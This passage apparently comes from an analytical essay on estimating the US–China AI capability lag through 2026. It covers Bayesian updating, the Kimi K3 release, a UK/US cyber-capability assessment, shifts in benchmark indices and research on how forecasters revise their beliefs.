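The formula assumes that the old estimate's standard deviation reflected its real uncertainty. Suppose an analyst in January 2025 still believed in a lag of 30 months, with a standard deviation of 6. The measurement from R1 was about 4 months, and if its error was 3 months, the formula moves the estimate to about 9 months. But the measurement was 26 months from the old estimate, almost four times the expected spread of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 months. If the analyst's beliefs had been right, a gap that large would occur about once in 10,000 cases. The analyst should therefore look for the false assumption behind the 30 months before trusting the formula's answer.

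A new training method can make an estimate wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower seven points behind is 14 months behind at the slower rate and 6 months behind at the faster one. An analyst who kept using the old rate would overestimate the lag by 8 months, however carefully they weighed each new score.

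One remedy is to assign a probability in advance to a break in the pattern. In this example, with invented numbers, the analyst gives a 90% chance that the old pattern holds, with each new Chinese model arriving about 9 months behind, and a 10% chance that a new pattern has begun, with a typical lag of 3 months. The lag has a standard deviation of 3 months under either pattern.

| New measurement | Its standard error | Probability that the pattern has changed |
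|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 18% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 69% |

The old pattern is still much more likely than a break if the measurement is the less accurate one, but a break is more likely than not if it is the accurate one. The accurate measurement also puts the model in question less than two months behind, whichever pattern is true. The next model should be about 9 months behind if the old pattern holds and 3 if it has changed. Much of the dispute after R1 was about the next model, although people argued as if it were about R1.

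### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June, Elon Musk had predicted that China would match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long" (Morales, 2026, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have*). Analysts had also not expected such a model until early 2027 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

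K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which is based on human preferences. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. According to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk from months to close to a few weeks. In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, Alberto replaced the experts' estimate of six to nine months with "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days".

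Moonshot itself had said that K3 performed worse overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) also placed it behind both, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 calculated that Chinese models lagged American ones by 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4–5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first index but never on the second.

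The shorter figure depends almost entirely on release dates. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) before it. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 100 days before K3, and thezvi judged K3 solidly behind it. If that is right, K3's lag was more than three months, even though most people could not use Mythos Preview.

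Suppose an analyst had put the lag at 6 months before K3, with a standard deviation of 2, and then applied the formula to both indices. Artificial Analysis gives about 1.5 months, and a standard error of 4 seems reasonable for an index that developers can prepare for. That moves the estimate to 5.1. Epoch AI's 5.3 months, with an error of 2, then moves it to 5.2. The standard deviations are guesses, and the two indices share some benchmarks. To get below 2 months from the Artificial Analysis result alone, the analyst would have to believe that it measured the lag to within about three weeks, even though the two indices differ by almost four months on the same model.

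K3's preliminary score was also exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, according to thezvi, whose own median guess was six months. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with DeepSeek V4's 1.6 trillion, and this explains much of the gain without any new method. K3 is therefore strong evidence that progress continued, but it gives little reason to think the trend had changed.

### The joint British and American test

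A week after the release, the UK and US governments' testing institutes published hacking results for K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the strongest American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
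| Attempts that completed the simulated attack | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the most capable |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

These results are hard to reconcile with a lag of zero, at least in hacking. Even with a 10% chance of success on each of the 41 flaws, K3 would fail on all of them only about 1% of the time. The flaws all come from one piece of software, so they are not fully independent, but the difference between zero and 20 successes is very large.

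The test is weaker evidence of K3's general ability. K3's overall cyber score is based only on the 41 flaws, while other models' scores are based on more tests. Chinese models may also be unusually weak at hacking if they learn partly from Claude, because Claude refuses many hacking requests and so provides few examples to copy. But K3 was behind in other difficult subjects too. It scored about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder.

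The July test should therefore have lowered confidence in the claim that China had caught up. It did not show that Chinese progress had stalled, because K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older.

### What changed by November?

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, not because it had become worse. Any model's lag also grows by one day each day while the frontier advances, so if K3 was 5.2 months behind on 16 July, it was 9.6 months behind by 27 November.

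This makes the country's lag grow between releases and drop with each new one. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January and K3 in July. If it were the only Chinese developer and each model arrived 4 months behind, the lag would climb from 4 months to 10 before the next release and average 7. A measurement taken on a release day would underestimate the average by three months, and one taken just before a release would overestimate it by the same amount.

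The index changed as well. In July, K3 scored 57 and Fable 5 scored 60, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. In late November, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method, which likely explains why the newer Moonshot model scored lower than the older one. The 3-point gap and the later gap of 11 to 12 points are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

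Several American models also came out just before the gloomy reports about China. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These models are real progress, but because they had just come out, a comparison made in late November was especially unfavorable to Chinese models.

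Part of the slowdown was real. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but did not, partly because American defences against distillation had become more effective, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size.

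The new limits on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so they can hardly have affected models that were already out. Some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would have an effect sooner, because they affect the later stages of training, while limits on computing power would affect the large first stage of training for the next flagships.

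Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. In the saw-tooth example, doubling the interval would raise the average lag from 7 months to 10, even if each model still arrived 4 months behind. Other Chinese developers would release models in some of the gaps, and those that train partly on Huawei chips are less exposed.

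The "up to nine months" reported in November is therefore a plausible forecast for 2027 but not evidence that the lag had already reached nine months. At about the same time, another index put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind an American model, according to EconoTimes, but a single new index deserves little weight. An analyst in early December had good reason to raise the forecast for next year, but much less to raise the estimate of the current lag.

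### How people revise their beliefs

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. The least skilled tended to either repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

This doesn't prove that smaller changes would improve anyone's forecasts. People who start close to the right answer don't need to change their forecasts much, and the researchers found that those who made small changes owed their advantage to better first forecasts. Still, a forecaster who had adjusted after each Chinese release in 2026 would have accounted for GLM-5.2 in June and needed a smaller change in July.

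Robert Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) explains why analysts often revise their estimates too little. The CIA failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Its analysts believed that he would crack down if protests seriously threatened him, so when he didn't, they concluded that the protests were not serious. Only his fall could have proved that belief wrong. Analysts made the same mistake in estimating Iraq's weapons, when they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

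Jervis had argued earlier that people explain away contrary evidence more easily when it arrives one piece at a time. An analyst who believes that Chinese laboratories only copy can attribute each good model to distillation and never ask which models copying could not have produced, while one who believes they have reached parity can dismiss each bad result as a poor choice of test.

People also overreact, especially to dramatic evidence. In a 1992 study, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky told people that a coin landed on one side three times in five, but not which side, and asked how confident they were that it favoured heads after seeing some results. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, because each has three more heads than tails. But people were much more confident after three heads out of three. First place on a single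 leaderboard can make people overconfident about a developer in the same way.

More recently, Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found in experiments that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. Their finding fits both errors in the Chinese case, where opinion shifted a great deal after an app topped the charts and much less over a year of steady index scores. Qian argues that fear of losing the race makes Americans believe selective evidence and overreact to it, and that many are still living in "the DeepSeek shock". Her explanation is plausible, but she doesn't test it.

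Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how to check for overreaction without knowing the right answer. If someone revises correctly, the squared changes in their estimate should add up, on average, to the reduction in its variance. Suppose someone thought K3 would arrive 7.5 months behind, with a standard deviation of 2, or a variance of 4. The squares of all their later changes should add up to no more than about 4 on average. A single jump from 7.5 months to zero adds about 56. One such jump could be right, but a person who makes them regularly is overreacting or was too sure at the start. The check works only for a fixed quantity, such as K3's lag on its release day, and not for the country's lag, which changes over time.

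### Keeping an honest record

A written record makes most of these mistakes easier to find. Each entry needs to give a date, an interval and which lag it describes. An analyst who wrongly remembers having expected K3 can find the mistake by rereading an entry such as "6 months, 90% interval 3 to 9, released models, 15 July 2026".

It also helps to decide in advance what would change the estimate. For example, scaling01 forecast in July 2026 that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. If no Chinese model reaches that level by the end of June 2027, the limits on chips and distillation are probably having a large effect, or the trend line was wrong. Mythos Preview's estimated score is also uncertain, so the analyst should decide beforehand which score counts as matching it.

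The record should separate new facts from new methods. Entries for the worked example might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Revision | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Lag of 6 months | Earlier tests | Starting estimate |
| 24 July | Lag at K3's release cut to 5.2 months | K3's scores on two indices | New facts |
| Autumn | No change | Artificial Analysis changed its index | New method |
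| 3 December | Forecast for 2027 raised; current lag unchanged | GLM-5.5 delay and limits on chip rental | New facts |

METR's March 2026 correction shows why it matters to separate changes in measurement from changes in capability. In February, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. In March, it corrected its statistical model, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, though its abilities had not changed. If horizons double every four months, that drop equals about one month of progress, so comparing the February figure with a later model's corrected one would underestimate the progress between them by about a month.

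METR published the change and explained how its modelling assumptions affected the results, so readers could recalculate their own comparisons. The correction was small compared with METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 6 to 98 hours.
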